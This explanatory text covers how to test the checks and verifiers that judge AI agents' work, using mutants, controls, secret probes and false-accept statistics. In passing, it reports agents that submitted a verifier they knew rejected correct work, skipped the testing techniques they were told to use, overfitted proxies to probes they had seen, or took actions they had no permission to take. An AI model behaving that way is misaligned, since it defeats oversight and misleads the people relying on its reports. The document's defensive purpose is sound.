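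Shortcuts are not always harder to catch than ordinary errors. Yin and colleagues included 798 attacks among their wrong cases. Verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra passed 7.4% of the attacks and failed to reject 5.4% of all wrong cases. For verifiers written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 0.8% and 4.0%.

### When the change does no harm

An *equivalent mutant* is a copy of correct work with a change that leaves it correct. Suppose a tester tries to put an old address in a customer file by swapping in a customer's older row, but both of that customer's rows have the same address. The file still gives the latest address, so the worker's proxy correctly passes it, even though this looks like a false accept. The repaired proxy rejects the file because it lacks the newest row. That looks like a success but is a false reject, so the repaired proxy should compare addresses instead of whole rows.

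Writing down the exact fault helps prevent this. The tester can confirm "this customer moved in March and the file has the January address", but "old address" is too vague. Last month's file is a valid probe only if a customer has joined or moved since then.

The proxy's verdict can't be used to decide whether a mutant is equivalent, because the probe is meant to test that verdict. Zhang and colleagues made mutants by altering correct results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and TB-Science, a similar one for scientific tasks. They either cut short the script that produced the result or changed an output file, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1, removing a record, reversing a comparison or emptying the file.

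| | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Altered results | 133 | 146 |
| Accepted by the official tests | 44 | 46 |
| Accepted and still correct | 34 | 41 |
| Accepted and wrong | 10 | 5 |
| α if every altered result counts as wrong | 33% | 32% |
| α without the accepted results that were still correct | 10% | 5% |

Most of the apparent false accepts were therefore equivalent mutants. In some, the cut removed only a line that printed a message. In the plate task, changing "less than or equal to zero" to "less than zero" in the program did not change the official test's result. If Zhang and colleagues had instead discarded every altered result that the tests accepted, they would have missed 15 real errors.

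The procedure calls for a review only when the tests accept an altered result, so a harmless change that the tests wrongly reject still counts as wrong in these figures. Reviewing every altered result would be safer but slower, and no program can decide in general whether two versions of a program always behave alike.

### Rejected for the right reason

A proxy can reject a probe without detecting the fault in it. The proxy may crash, run out of time or reject the probe over something irrelevant, such as the file's name. So Yin and colleagues do not count a crash as a detection when they test their own cases.

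The simplest way to check whether a proxy fails a mutant because of its planted fault is to also run the proxy on the correct work the mutant came from. If the proxy consistently passes the correct version and fails the mutant, the fault must have made the difference, since nothing else changed. If it fails both, the mutant's failure isn't evidence that the proxy detected the fault.

Verifiers that reject correct work as well as wrong work are common. In one set of runs by Yin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote verifiers for 222 tasks under each of four settings. In each setting, 68 to 75 of the verifiers rejected every case they received. All of these would have scored perfectly on negative probes alone.

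In one banking task, Astra's verifier had a list of permitted operations that omitted a harmless database query, so it rejected all nine correct solutions, each of which included the query. While writing the verifier, the agent had tested it on a solution that was meant to be correct, and the verifier had rejected that too. The agent acknowledged the problem but had no test runs left, so it submitted the verifier anyway.

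A single positive control may not be enough. In another eight verifiers that Yin and colleagues examined, the agent's own correct examples passed only because they happened to meet a condition that the task did not impose. One agent repaired a bug by editing one file and tested its verifier on that repair. The verifier then rejected valid repairs that edited a different file. Bercovich attributes many such faults to authors who design a verifier around their own solution. Positive controls should therefore include correct work that differs from the author's, such as the reordered file and the married couple. Bercovich also advises rerunning the normal solution after closing a loophole, because the change may have made the task impossible.

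### Testing the probes

A set of probes can have gaps of its own. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this before they evaluated Veritas, their system for generating verifiers. They planned to compare its verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official verifiers, so they first had to find out where the official verdicts were reliable. They certified a task only if it passed a series of gates:

- The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
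- It accepts some of the candidate solutions and rejects others.
- When someone deletes one check from the verifier, its verdict on at least one candidate changes.
- A person reviews every candidate whose verdict differs from the intended one, and decides whether the candidate or the verifier is at fault.
- Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

Deleting a check shows whether any probe depends on it. If the tester removes the "newest row" condition from the repaired customer-file proxy, the file with the oldest addresses passes, which reveals that the check is missing. Without that file, nobody would notice, because the other probes would all still fail. The untouched file has duplicates, and the other three are missing customers, assuming that at least one customer joined this month.

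Zhang and colleagues applied all five gates to τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science they did not delete checks or repeat the runs, so the labels there are less secure. They also note that certification shows only that a verifier separates the candidates they built, not every candidate an agent could produce.

They then measured how well generated verifiers agreed with the official verdicts, using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

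κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of matching verdicts and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues counted a missing verdict as wrong. The table compares Veritas with the best of seven other harnesses on each benchmark, all using the model GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best other harness |
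|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.787 | 0.726 (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.693 (pi) |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.465 | 0.387 (Codex CLI) |
| TB-Science | 0.548 | 0.474 (OpenCode) |

Veritas came first on all four, but the margins are small and mostly come from single runs. Two runs of Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead there. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, Codex CLI did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where they could be compared.

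These figures don't measure how well a worker checks its own output. The agent that writes the verifier never does the task or sees an attempt at it, so it has no work of its own to defend or copy a mistake from. The figures also don't measure the effect of probing, because every harness went through the same probe and had one chance to repair its verifier.

Zhang and colleagues tried adding a step that tested each verifier on more wrong candidates, but it did not improve agreement enough to meet their standard for keeping it, probably because most of the remaining errors were false rejects. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected the untouched starting state on 97% of tasks but accepted the reference solution on only 45%.

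## Who should write the probes, and when should they run?

Someone other than the worker should write at least some of the probes. Whoever writes a probe can only plant faults they think of, and a worker that has misread the task will probably repeat the misreading in its probes. The probes should run once the worker can no longer change the proxy, but before the proxy measures any real work.

### One customer, two email addresses

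The repaired proxy for the customer file still treats every email address as a separate customer. Suppose a tester makes a test file in which one invented customer, Maria Lopez, has two rows with the same name and date of birth, but one has her work email and the other her private one. The task is to keep one row per customer, so an output with both rows is wrong. The proxy passes that output because each address appears exactly once, and it fails the correct output because one of the addresses is missing.

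A worker that equates "customer" with "email address" won't think of this probe. It would count two customers in the test file and accept the output with both rows as correct. If it happened to write such a file, it would label the file a positive control. It could keep inventing tests with missing, repeated and outdated email addresses without exposing this mistake.

### The worker as author

Having the worker write the probes takes the least extra effort, and the worker knows where the job was difficult. Yossi Kreinin, a programmer, suggests that people who write tests before the code tend to miss the hard cases, because they don't yet know which cases are hard. An outsider who writes probes from the task alone could miss them for the same reason.

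However, workers often make little use of the testing techniques they are told to use. In September 2026, Dan Luu, who published Kreinin's comment, compared 26 prompts asking agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to implement Zstd, a data-compression format, in Rust. Most of the prompts named a testing or proof technique, and one added no instructions. Four further conditions supplied a "skill", a file of written guidance. Luu ran each condition 160 times and counted how often the program passed every hidden test. No condition was far ahead of the rest, and the agents without extra instructions did better than average.

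The run records suggest why. Agents told to use mutation testing, the technique closest to negative probing, rarely did so. They mostly wrote ordinary tests and altered a few things along the way. Other agents were told to use differential testing, which means giving the same input to independently written programs and comparing the results. In 135 of the 160 runs the agent did something of the kind, but none wrote two full implementations. Where a comparison might have exposed a bug, the agents had written the same thing twice, so both versions contained the bug.

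Luu's own skill performed best. Its instructions were to list plausible alternative interpretations of the risky parts and devise a check on which those interpretations give different results. This is also a good way to write probes. In the customer file, "customer" could mean a person, an email address or a household. Maria Lopez's two rows distinguish the first meaning from the second, and the married couple who share an address distinguish the first from the third.

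Even with this instruction, some agents chose inputs that could not reveal the fault. A Zstd program has to read certain bits in the reverse of the order it wrote them. One agent saw that this was risky, derived the expected result independently and audited its code, but its program still got the order wrong. Its test missed the error because the input was a palindrome, which gives the same result in either order. A customer file in which everyone has exactly one email address has the same weakness, because "one row per customer" and "one row per email address" produce the same output.

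Luu warns against reading much into the ranking, since chance could explain many of the differences. The agents were also writing a program rather than probing a proxy. Still, an orchestrator that only tells a worker to "test your proxy with wrong work" should expect the worker to try an empty file or two and report back confidently. The orchestrator would do better to require the worker to submit its probes, each with a note of the requirement it breaks, and then run them itself. In Luu's experience, agents add useful tests fairly reliably once a person has set up a sensible structure for them.

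### A second agent that sees only the task

A second agent can read the task and the company's file without seeing the worker's script or proxy. It then has to decide for itself what identifies a customer. It may still choose the email address, especially if it runs on the same model, but it does not start from the worker's answer.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, used this separation to produce training tasks for agents that operate desktop and web applications. Each task involves three agents:

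- A Generator builds the starting state of the application and a "golden" state in which the task is done.
- A Discriminator writes the program that scores attempts. It sees the task and both states, but not the Generator's scripts or working directory.
- An orchestrator runs the scoring program on both states and orders further rounds until the program can tell them apart and meets several other conditions.

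The starting state is a negative probe and the golden state is a positive control, and whoever wrote the proxy wrote neither. Wang and colleagues argue that a single agent that built the states and wrote the proxy would tend to write a program that re-checks its own construction steps instead of the task. The worker that misread "latest address" did much the same.

Telling the start from the finish is an easy test, though, and even the worker's original proxy for the customer file passes it. CUA-Gym therefore adds a filter in which several models vote on each task's quality, including how easily an agent could cheat, and another agent attempts the task. Training on a sample of the 32,112 resulting tasks raised one model's score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use, from 54.5% to 62.1%. That gain comes from the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the separation contributed.

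More direct evidence comes from *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), a system that builds games to test whether AI players will betray, deceive or cooperate. At first, the agent that built a game also wrote a custom judge for it. Gu and colleagues compared these judges' verdicts with human labels, and did the same for a general rubric the system had written before choosing any game.

| Cases | Custom judge agreed with people | General rubric agreed with people |
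|---|---|---|
| 57 from existing games | 77.2% | 86.0% |
| 54 from newly generated games | 83.3% | 88.9% |

The gaps are small, and Gu and colleagues attribute the custom judges' extra errors mainly to implementation mistakes. But knowing how the game worked evidently gave the custom judges no advantage.

The orchestrator should start the second agent, because workers seldom do. When Luu told agents to audit their finished code, 152 of 160 did, but most audited in the same session and often repeated their original mistake. Only 42 used an independent agent. Those runs scored worse than the others, possibly because agents asked for help when their work was already going badly. A worker that starts a second agent also writes that agent's instructions, and can pass on its own misreading in them.

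An author that works only from the task will have trouble finding shortcuts, because it hasn't seen the proxy. The orchestrator can have another agent read the finished proxy and look for ways to satisfy it without doing the task.

### A person as author or reviewer

Someone at the company may know things that appear in neither the task nor the file, and that no agent could be expected to work out from the task alone. For example, the company may once have offered new customers a discount, and many existing customers may have signed up again with a second address to get it.

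People's time is expensive, so a common compromise is for agents to write the probes and a person to review them. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, did this for 20 tasks in simulated business databases. A program compares the database before and after each run and labels the run a success, a harmless failure or damage, meaning a change outside the scope of the task. Khurdi accepted no task without the following scripts:

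- An oracle script, which carries out a correct solution that the program must label a success.
- A counterexample that does damage.
- A counterexample that fails harmlessly.
- For tasks in which the agent ought to refuse something, a counterexample that refuses properly and changes nothing.

Agents wrote 17 of the 20 tasks, each of which then went through individual review. Across 79 verdicts on the scripts, the review found no case where the line between harmless failure and damage had shifted.

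People writing probes can easily overlook the damaging counterexample, where the work reaches the goal but harms something else, because they naturally focus on the goal. In one of Khurdi's tasks, an agent is asked to reopen an incident report and to advance a change that lacks the required approval. It should reopen the report and leave the change alone. The verifier that came with the underlying benchmark checked only whether the report was open and the change had stayed at its stage. In 58 runs, agents took actions they had no permission to take. The verifier failed all 37 runs in which the agent advanced the change, but passed all 21 in which it edited something else, such as the description or the closing notes. For the customer file, the equivalent probe is a script that produces a perfect output but also overwrites the company's original.

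Even a review can take more time than a small job justifies. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents write whole software projects from a specification. After the automated validation, a person still spends one to two hours inspecting each task. That is reasonable for a test that many models will take, but for a single clean-up of a customer file, it might be quicker to check the output by hand. A quicker form of review is for the second agent to list what is unclear about the task and ask the company. The company can answer a question such as "Can one customer have two email addresses?" in a minute, and the answer settles how to label the probe.

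### The order of operations

The following procedure keeps the worker from fitting the proxy to its work or to the probes:

1. The worker proposes a proxy before it starts the task.
2. The orchestrator freezes the proxy by copying it to a place where the worker can't write, and from then on uses only that copy.
3. The orchestrator runs the frozen proxy on negative probes and positive controls, including some that the worker did not write.
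4. If the proxy passes a probe or fails a control, the orchestrator sends it back for repair and freezes the new version.
5. The orchestrator reruns the old probes and controls and adds fresh probes that the worker has not seen. Any error leads back to step 4.
6. When the proxy makes no errors, the worker does the task and the orchestrator measures the result.

The freeze has to come before the draw in steps 3 and 5. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a paper on benchmarking computer hardware, makes this point about Freivalds' check, a quick way to verify the product of two large matrices. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the checker applies a random vector x to both sides and compares the results. If the claimed product is wrong by a matrix E, the results differ by Ex. A producer who knows x in advance can choose an arbitrarily large error for which Ex = 0. With x = (1,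 1), for example, a row that is 5 too high in one entry and 5 too low in the other passes the check. One remedy is to compute x from the claimed product after the producer has handed it over. Similarly, a worker can't fit its proxy to probes that the orchestrator draws only after the freeze.

One round of repair is often not enough. In each of Zero2Repo's validation rounds, a coding agent first solved the task. The validation process then deliberately broke the passing solution, replaced it with an empty or hollow one, or added a forbidden shortcut, and the hidden tests had to reject every altered version. Each round began with a new solution, so it also produced new broken versions. Of the first 11 tasks, only one had no defects in its first round, and one needed four rounds. In one case the tests accepted a program that broke an explicit ban on input and output, and in another no test enforced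 a rule about status codes. Some defects lay outside the tests, such as a set of tools that included the original program the agent was supposed to recreate.

Fig's orchestrator applies a simpler version of steps 3 and 4. The agent that builds a game also writes two scripted players, one that performs the behaviour under study and one that takes an honest alternative. The orchestrator runs both and rejects the scenario if their actions or outcomes are identical. This catches games in which the behaviour makes no difference, but not games whose builder misunderstood the behaviour, because the builder also wrote both scripts.

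If the repair budget runs out, the orchestrator should treat the proxy as unusable. Fig's orchestrator records a job as failed when the building agent runs out of steps, tokens or time, or when any check fails. For the customer file, the orchestrator could ask a different author for a new proxy or have a person inspect the output. It should not use the version with the fewest errors, because a pass from that version might be one of its remaining errors. The number of repairs should also be limited, for example to the single rewrite that Veritas allows, because each attempt gives a poor proxy another chance to pass by luck.

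**If the task changes**, the procedure starts again, beginning with the labels. For example, if the company decides that a married couple who share an email address should get one row between them, the output that keeps a separate row for each spouse changes from a positive control to a negative probe. A proxy that handled every case correctly before may now be wrong about that one, so its old results don't carry over.

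### What the worker may see

When the orchestrator rejects a proxy, the most helpful thing it can send back to the worker is the probe that the proxy wrongly accepted. That probe is then no longer a reliable test, because the worker can write a rule that catches only that file.

Suppose the proxy passes the output with 500 customers deleted, which has 8,900 rows, and the orchestrator shows this file to the worker. The worker might repair the proxy by comparing the output with the company's file, customer by customer, or by requiring at least 9,000 rows. Both repairs reject that file. A fresh probe with 200 customers missing has 9,200 rows, so it passes the row count but fails the comparison.

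The orchestrator can reveal less by naming only the broken requirement ("customers are missing") or by reporting only that the proxy passed something it should have failed. The probe then stays useful for longer, but the worker has less information to guide the repair. A worker that can submit many versions can also learn about the probes from the verdicts alone. Probes the worker has seen are still worth rerunning after each repair, because they show whether it has undone an earlier one.

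A related problem in computer security shows why fresh probes should also be secret. Agents often choose online tools by their descriptions, so an impostor can copy a trusted tool's description and behave differently. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records the trusted tool's responses to a bank of test inputs, then later secretly picks some of those inputs, sends them to a candidate tool and compares the responses. These probes are ordinary inputs with known answers, not wrong work, but the tool's incentive is similar to that of a worker whose proxy has to pass the probes.

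Suppose an impostor answers correctly on a fraction ρ of the inputs. If the test always uses the same inputs, the impostor can make sure that its correct answers cover all of them, and it passes however many there are. If the tester picks inputs at random and in secret, each has a probability ρ of falling where the impostor answers correctly. All m of them do so with probability ρᵐ, so the tester detects the impostor with probability

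1 − ρᵐ.

Ten secret probes catch an impostor that is right on 90% of inputs about 65% of the time, and 44 catch it about 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that secret sampling approached these rates, while a fixed set of probes failed at every size.

This impostor resembles a proxy that a worker has patched to reject every probe the worker has seen. Rerunning those probes will never expose the proxy, but a few secret ones may. The formula assumes that the tester draws at random from the full range of cases, which a bank of probes rarely covers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two of the ten altered tools differed from the originals only in ways that no input in the bank could reveal, so both passed at every sample size. Similarly, if nobody has added Maria Lopez's two rows to the bank, secret draws from it won't reveal that the proxy wrongly treats email addresses as customers.

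The probes should also sit outside the agent's environment, because an agent that can run commands can read any file it has access to, even if it has been told not to. Zero2Repo keeps its deliberately wrong projects out of the container where the agent works and never returns its hidden tests' output to the agent.

Keeping probes secret makes it harder for others to repeat a test. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* points out that publishing a record's random seed lets anyone verify the record, but also gives the seed to anyone who wants to cheat. A team that publishes its probes can still use them to document how it tested an old proxy, but it will need new probes to test the next one.

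## How much does a clean result prove?

If a proxy rejects all 20 negative probes, the usual calculation puts its false-accept rate (α) below about 14%. That figure covers only errors like the ones in the probes, and workers may make others. The orchestrator also needs to know how likely work that passes the proxy is to be correct. That depends on α, how often the worker succeeds, how often the proxy rejects correct work (β), and how many attempts the worker gets.

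### The bound on α

A proxy is a classifier: it sorts work into two classes, pass and fail, and sometimes chooses the wrong one. If it passes each wrong piece of work with probability α, independently of the others, it rejects n probes in a row with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. When α is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. The usual convention is to rule out every α for which a clean run has less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − α)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for α gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

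α ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Probes, all rejected | Upper bound on α |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 209 | 1.4% |
| 299 | 1% |

Beyond the first row or two, 3/n is close enough.

For 209 probes, Bhardwaj and colleagues report 1.8% instead of 1.4%, because they use a two-sided Wilson interval. This interval contains every α that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate:

|observed rate − α| ≤ z √(α(1 − α)/n)

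When the observed rate is 0, squaring both sides and rearranging gives α ≤ z²/(n + z²). For a two-sided 95% interval, z is 1.96, so the bound is 3.84/212.84, or 1.8%. Most of the difference from the one-sided bound arises because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the one-sided bound allows 5% at the only end that matters here. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the exact formula gives 1.75%.

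An earlier version of their paper mistakenly gave 1.4% because it divided by all 271 mutants, including 62 that were correct work and so could not be falsely accepted. An outside reviewer caught the error.

The bound also assumes that the tester ran one proxy, once, on a number of probes chosen in advance. If a worker submits ten different proxies in turn, each with α = 14%, and the tester runs 20 new probes on each, every proxy has a 5% chance of a clean run. The chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, so an orchestrator that takes the first clean proxy and quotes the 14% bound overstates its evidence. A tester who keeps adding probes and checks the bound after each one also needs a higher upper bound. On one set of data, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 6.6% for a fixed number of probes and 19.2% if the bound must hold whenever the tester stops.

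### Probes are not a random sample of errors

The more serious problem is that the calculation treats the probes as a random sample of the wrong work that workers hand in, when in practice they are faults that somebody thought of.

Suppose 7 in 10 wrong customer files have missing customers or old addresses. The other 3 in 10 keep two rows for one person who has two email addresses, like Maria Lopez. The repaired proxy rejects every file in the first group and passes every file in the second, so its α is 30%. A tester who never thought of people with two addresses could build 209 probes from the first group, see the proxy reject them all, and conclude that α is below 1.4%. Another thousand probes of the same kind would lower that bound further, but α would still be 30%.

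In general, α is a weighted average over kinds of error:

α = w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + w₃α₃ + …

Here w₁ is the share of workers' errors that are of the first kind, α₁ is the proxy's false-accept rate on that kind, and so on. Probes can measure α₁ or α₂ if the tester builds probes of those kinds. They give no information about the shares, or about kinds the tester left out.

The kinds of error that the probes omit may well be the ones that matter, since an agent and its check can both miss the same errors. In related research, Bhardwaj and colleagues had two instances of one model work in sequence, and on 90% of the missions where either failed, both did. They have not yet measured how often an agent and a check fail together.

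### A clean score that did not last

The same team has published the most detailed measurement so far of what probes reveal about hand-written checks. It covers their own catalogue of loops and uses two kinds of mutant that they made.

A program made the mechanical mutants by damaging finished work that a loop's check had accepted. To keep the program from favouring faults that the checks already caught, the team wrote an automated test that inspects the program's code. The test stops the build if any part of the program loads a check, reads a check's source, treats a named loop specially or launches another program. The mutants still aren't fully independent of the checks, because the same people wrote the checks and the program, and inspecting the code can't show whether they had the checks in mind when they wrote it.

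A program that damages one file at a time cannot break a requirement that links two files, such as "every module has a test". So five AI agents wrote more mutants. Each agent saw a loop's prompt, description and finished work, but not the check. It had to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its purpose. One split a password across two pieces of text so that a search for passwords would miss it. Another pinned a software dependency to a version that had never been released. Others kept the heading of a contract clause and negated the obligation underneath. These mutants exposed 16 defects, four of them in the loop that required a test for every module.

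The 47 vacuous checks mentioned earlier come from this project, but the number needs some care. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 as vacuous, yet their own breakdown is more varied:

- 20 checks passed a wrong mutant.
- 14 still passed one after an incomplete repair.
- 2 rejected correct work.
- 11 reported that they could not run when they should have rejected the work.

Only 34 of the 47 are therefore false accepts. The total is also a count of defects rather than loops, so it does not mean that 47 of the 57 loops had a faulty check.

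Faults of the last kind had a large effect on the measurement. At one stage 24 checks wrongly reported that they could not run, which removed 84 of the 233 mechanical mutants from the calculation. (The breakdown has only 11 such faults because it counts the defects that the team's regression tests now cover.) The false-accept rate on the remaining mutants looked perfect, partly because the difficult cases no longer counted. Before that, the software that ran the tests could handle only one type of check and skipped the others without reporting them, so it covered just 34 loops. A clean result should always come with the number of probes that produced no verdict.

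After the repairs, the checks rejected all 209 wrong mutants. The team then froze the checks, made a new family of mutants, and recorded every result before repairing anything.

| Test | Loops covered | Wrong mutants passed | 95% Wilson interval for α | Correct mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical mutants, after repairs | 57 | 0 of 171 | 0–2.2% | 0 of 62 |
| Model-written mutants, after repairs | 10 | 0 of 38 | 0–9.2% | Not measured |
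| Fresh mutants, frozen checks | 54 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 14.4–35.4% | 0 of 35 |

The mechanical mutants covered 57 of the catalogue's 69 loops, and the first row counts only those 57. The paper lists 11 exclusions, such as loops that need software the team doesn't distribute, but 69 minus 57 is 12. The combined figure of 209 mutants has no single loop count because at least one loop with model-written mutants was not among the 57.

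The first result was clean because of *saturation*, meaning the probes had nothing left to find. The team had already used these mutants to find defects in the checks, and had repaired the checks until they rejected the mutants. Running the same mutants again could show only that the repairs worked.

The mechanical mutants also varied little, because all 171 came from three operations: emptying the file, filling it with blank space, or replacing its contents with filler text. Each operation destroys everything in the file, so the three are much the same probe. The mutants were spread over 57 loops, an average of three per check. Even with three independent probes, the upper bound on α for any one check would be 63%.

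The fresh mutants kept the structure of the work but removed its content. They included records with every required field present but blank, documents with headings and no text, and programs whose functions did nothing. Ten of the 14 false accepts came from checks on the items of a collection that was now empty. One came from a test suite that looped over deleted records. In the other three, a privacy policy, a confidentiality agreement and a data-processing agreement passed with nothing under some of their headings. The team had found and repaired the same fault in a fourth check, for operating manuals, but had not looked for it in these three. The original mechanical mutants could not reveal it there because they deleted the headings as well.

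The figure of 23.3% is not the checks' true α either, because it applies only to hollow work, which real workers may hand in more or less often than other kinds of wrong work. It also depends on a review of the labels. The checks passed 21 of 67 fresh mutants, but the review found that seven of these were correct work. For example, one task was to remove fixed pauses from some tests, and the mutant did so by emptying them. The team did not review the 46 mutants that the checks rejected. If some of those were also correct, the true figure for this family is above 23.3%, and the checks made some false rejects as well.

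In this preprint, Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the loops, the checks and the programs that made most of the mutants themselves, and they have not applied the method to anyone else's checks. They present the method as their contribution and warn against applying their rates to other systems. The checks had no false accepts on 209 old mutants but 14 on 60 new ones, and this comparison is more useful than either rate alone.

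### Do mutants resemble real errors?

Software testers have studied for decades whether tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. They call a mutant *coupled* to a real fault if the tests that detect one tend to detect the other. Mutants are popular partly because real faults are hard to collect. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce the faults in several curated collections, which succeeded for only 52% of the faults.

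According to the survey in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), Daran and Thévenod-Fosse made the first experimental comparison of mutants and real faults and found that they produced similar failures. In 2014 Just and colleagues examined whether test suites that catch more mutants also catch more real faults, after allowing for how much of the program the tests run. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite that study and call the overall evidence mixed but broadly supportive. Patterson and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults when the aim is to decide which tests to run first.

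A newer experiment uses errors made by language models. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 models to review small circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Each reviewer read a specification and one design, without running anything, and judged whether the design was correct. For 42 of the specifications Mahmud had a correct design, a design that a language model had got wrong, and a mutant with one planted change. Across all 12 reviewers, the results were:

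| Wrong designs | Judged correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own errors | 28 of 504 | 5.6% |
| Mutants | 9 of 504 | 1.8% |

The reviewers missed the models' errors about three times as often as they missed the mutants. Mahmud suggests that a mutant, such as a flipped comparison, is easier to notice than a model's own error, because the model's error is in code that the model generated to look right.

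That explanation may not apply to a proxy that runs the code, since how plausible code looks does not affect whether it passes a test. The errors also came from one family of older models, Qwen2.5-Coder, and the 504 judgements all concern the same 42 specifications. Still, the difference went in the same direction for 10 of the 12 reviewers, and it is the most direct evidence available that probes made by small edits can make a proxy look better than it is.

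The experiment also shows how much a few wrong labels can matter. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of designs and found that in six of them the supposedly wrong design was equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of a quirk in the simulator. Those six designs accounted for half the errors the reviewers seemed to have missed.

One problem with mechanical mutants is that they contain a limited range of faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the standard editing rules may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few errors in algorithms and data structures. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) lists 13 types of defect that have no counterpart in the standard rules, including some timing and packaging faults.

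Mutants written by language models may come closer to real errors. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis that found them better than rule-based mutants at imitating real bugs. In *WitnessGym* (2026), 700 injected bugs resembled 700 historical ones in a blind comparison by two models. But a bug that looks realistic to a model can still be easier for a proxy to catch than a real one.

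A better comparison looks at which tests fail on each bug. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses the Ochiai coefficient for this. In its standard form, the coefficient divides the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the real bug by the geometric mean of the number that fail on each. It equals 1 if exactly the same tests fail on both and 0 if no test fails on both. A team that keeps its workers' wrong outputs could check its mutants against them in the same way, or use the outputs directly as probes.

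### How likely is passed work to be right?

Suppose that the worker gets a task right with probability p. Work can pass because it is right and the proxy accepts it, which has probability p(1 − β), or because it is wrong and the proxy accepts it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)α. The share of passed work that is right is therefore:

P(right | pass) = p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

If a worker attempts 1,000 tasks with p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, it gets 600 right, and the proxy passes 540 of those. If α is 1.8%, the proxy also passes about 7 of the 400 wrong results, so 98.7% of passed work is right. If α is 23.3%, it passes about 93 of them, and the share falls to 85.3%. The next table varies p and adds the 5.6% rate that Mahmud found for models' own errors.

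| Worker's success rate (p) | α = 1.8% | α = 5.6% | α = 23.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| 10% | 84.7% | 64.1% | 30.0% |

The same proxy gives much better evidence about a strong worker than about a weak one. With 20 clean probes, the upper bound on how often the proxy passes wrong work is 14%. At that rate, about 91% of the work it passes would be correct for the worker that succeeds 60% of the time, but only if the probes were a fair sample of that worker's errors.

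The overall pass rate can be close to the true success rate even when α is high. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) points out that the pass rate minus the true success rate equals the share of all work that passes wrongly minus the share that fails wrongly. In the example, where α = 23.3%, the proxy passes 63.3% of all work, and the true success rate is 60%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, since 9.3% of all work passes wrongly and 6% fails wrongly, but about one in seven passed results is wrong.

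Small error rates also build up when one step feeds the next. If five steps all pass and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 94% at α = 1.8% and 45% at α = 23.3%. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the errors not to be independent, because later steps inherit errors from earlier ones and checks from one team reflect the same habits. They have not measured how much this changes these probabilities.

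### What retries change

A reported α means little without the number of attempts the system allows. The chance that at least one of m independent wrong attempts gets past the proxy is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, as given earlier. For five attempts, that chance is about 9% when α is 1.8% and 73% when α is 23.3%.

Real attempts resemble one another, which usually lowers these figures. If the worker submits the same wrong file five times, an ordinary test gives the same verdict each time, so the chance of a false accept stays at α. The chance is also lower if α is an average over very different checks. For example, some checks in the frozen test may accept nearly all hollow work while others accept none, however many times the worker tries.

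A worker that repairs only what the proxy flags can do worse than the formula predicts. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that such repairs make α rise with each attempt, but they don't yet have enough data to test this.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that retries do not make accepted work less reliable if every attempt has the same independent chance of being right. However many attempts the worker makes, the share of accepted work that is right equals the value of the formula above, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. In the example with α = 23.3%, more attempts would get more work accepted, but 85.3% of it would still be right.

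The result changes when the worker can't do some of the tasks. Suppose the worker always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, and the proxy judges each attempt independently. After five attempts, almost every task the worker can do has passed, but so have 73% of the tasks it can't do. The share of accepted work that is right falls from 85.3% to 67%. With α = 1.8%, it falls from 98.7% to 94.5%.

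Real workers seem to fall somewhere between these two cases. Iyengar tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 mathematics problems. Its attempts succeeded 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

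Running the proxy again on the same attempt adds little evidence if its errors are systematic. When Mahmud asked three of the model reviewers for five verdicts each on every design, each reviewer's five verdicts all agreed on 93–94% of the designs, and taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy.

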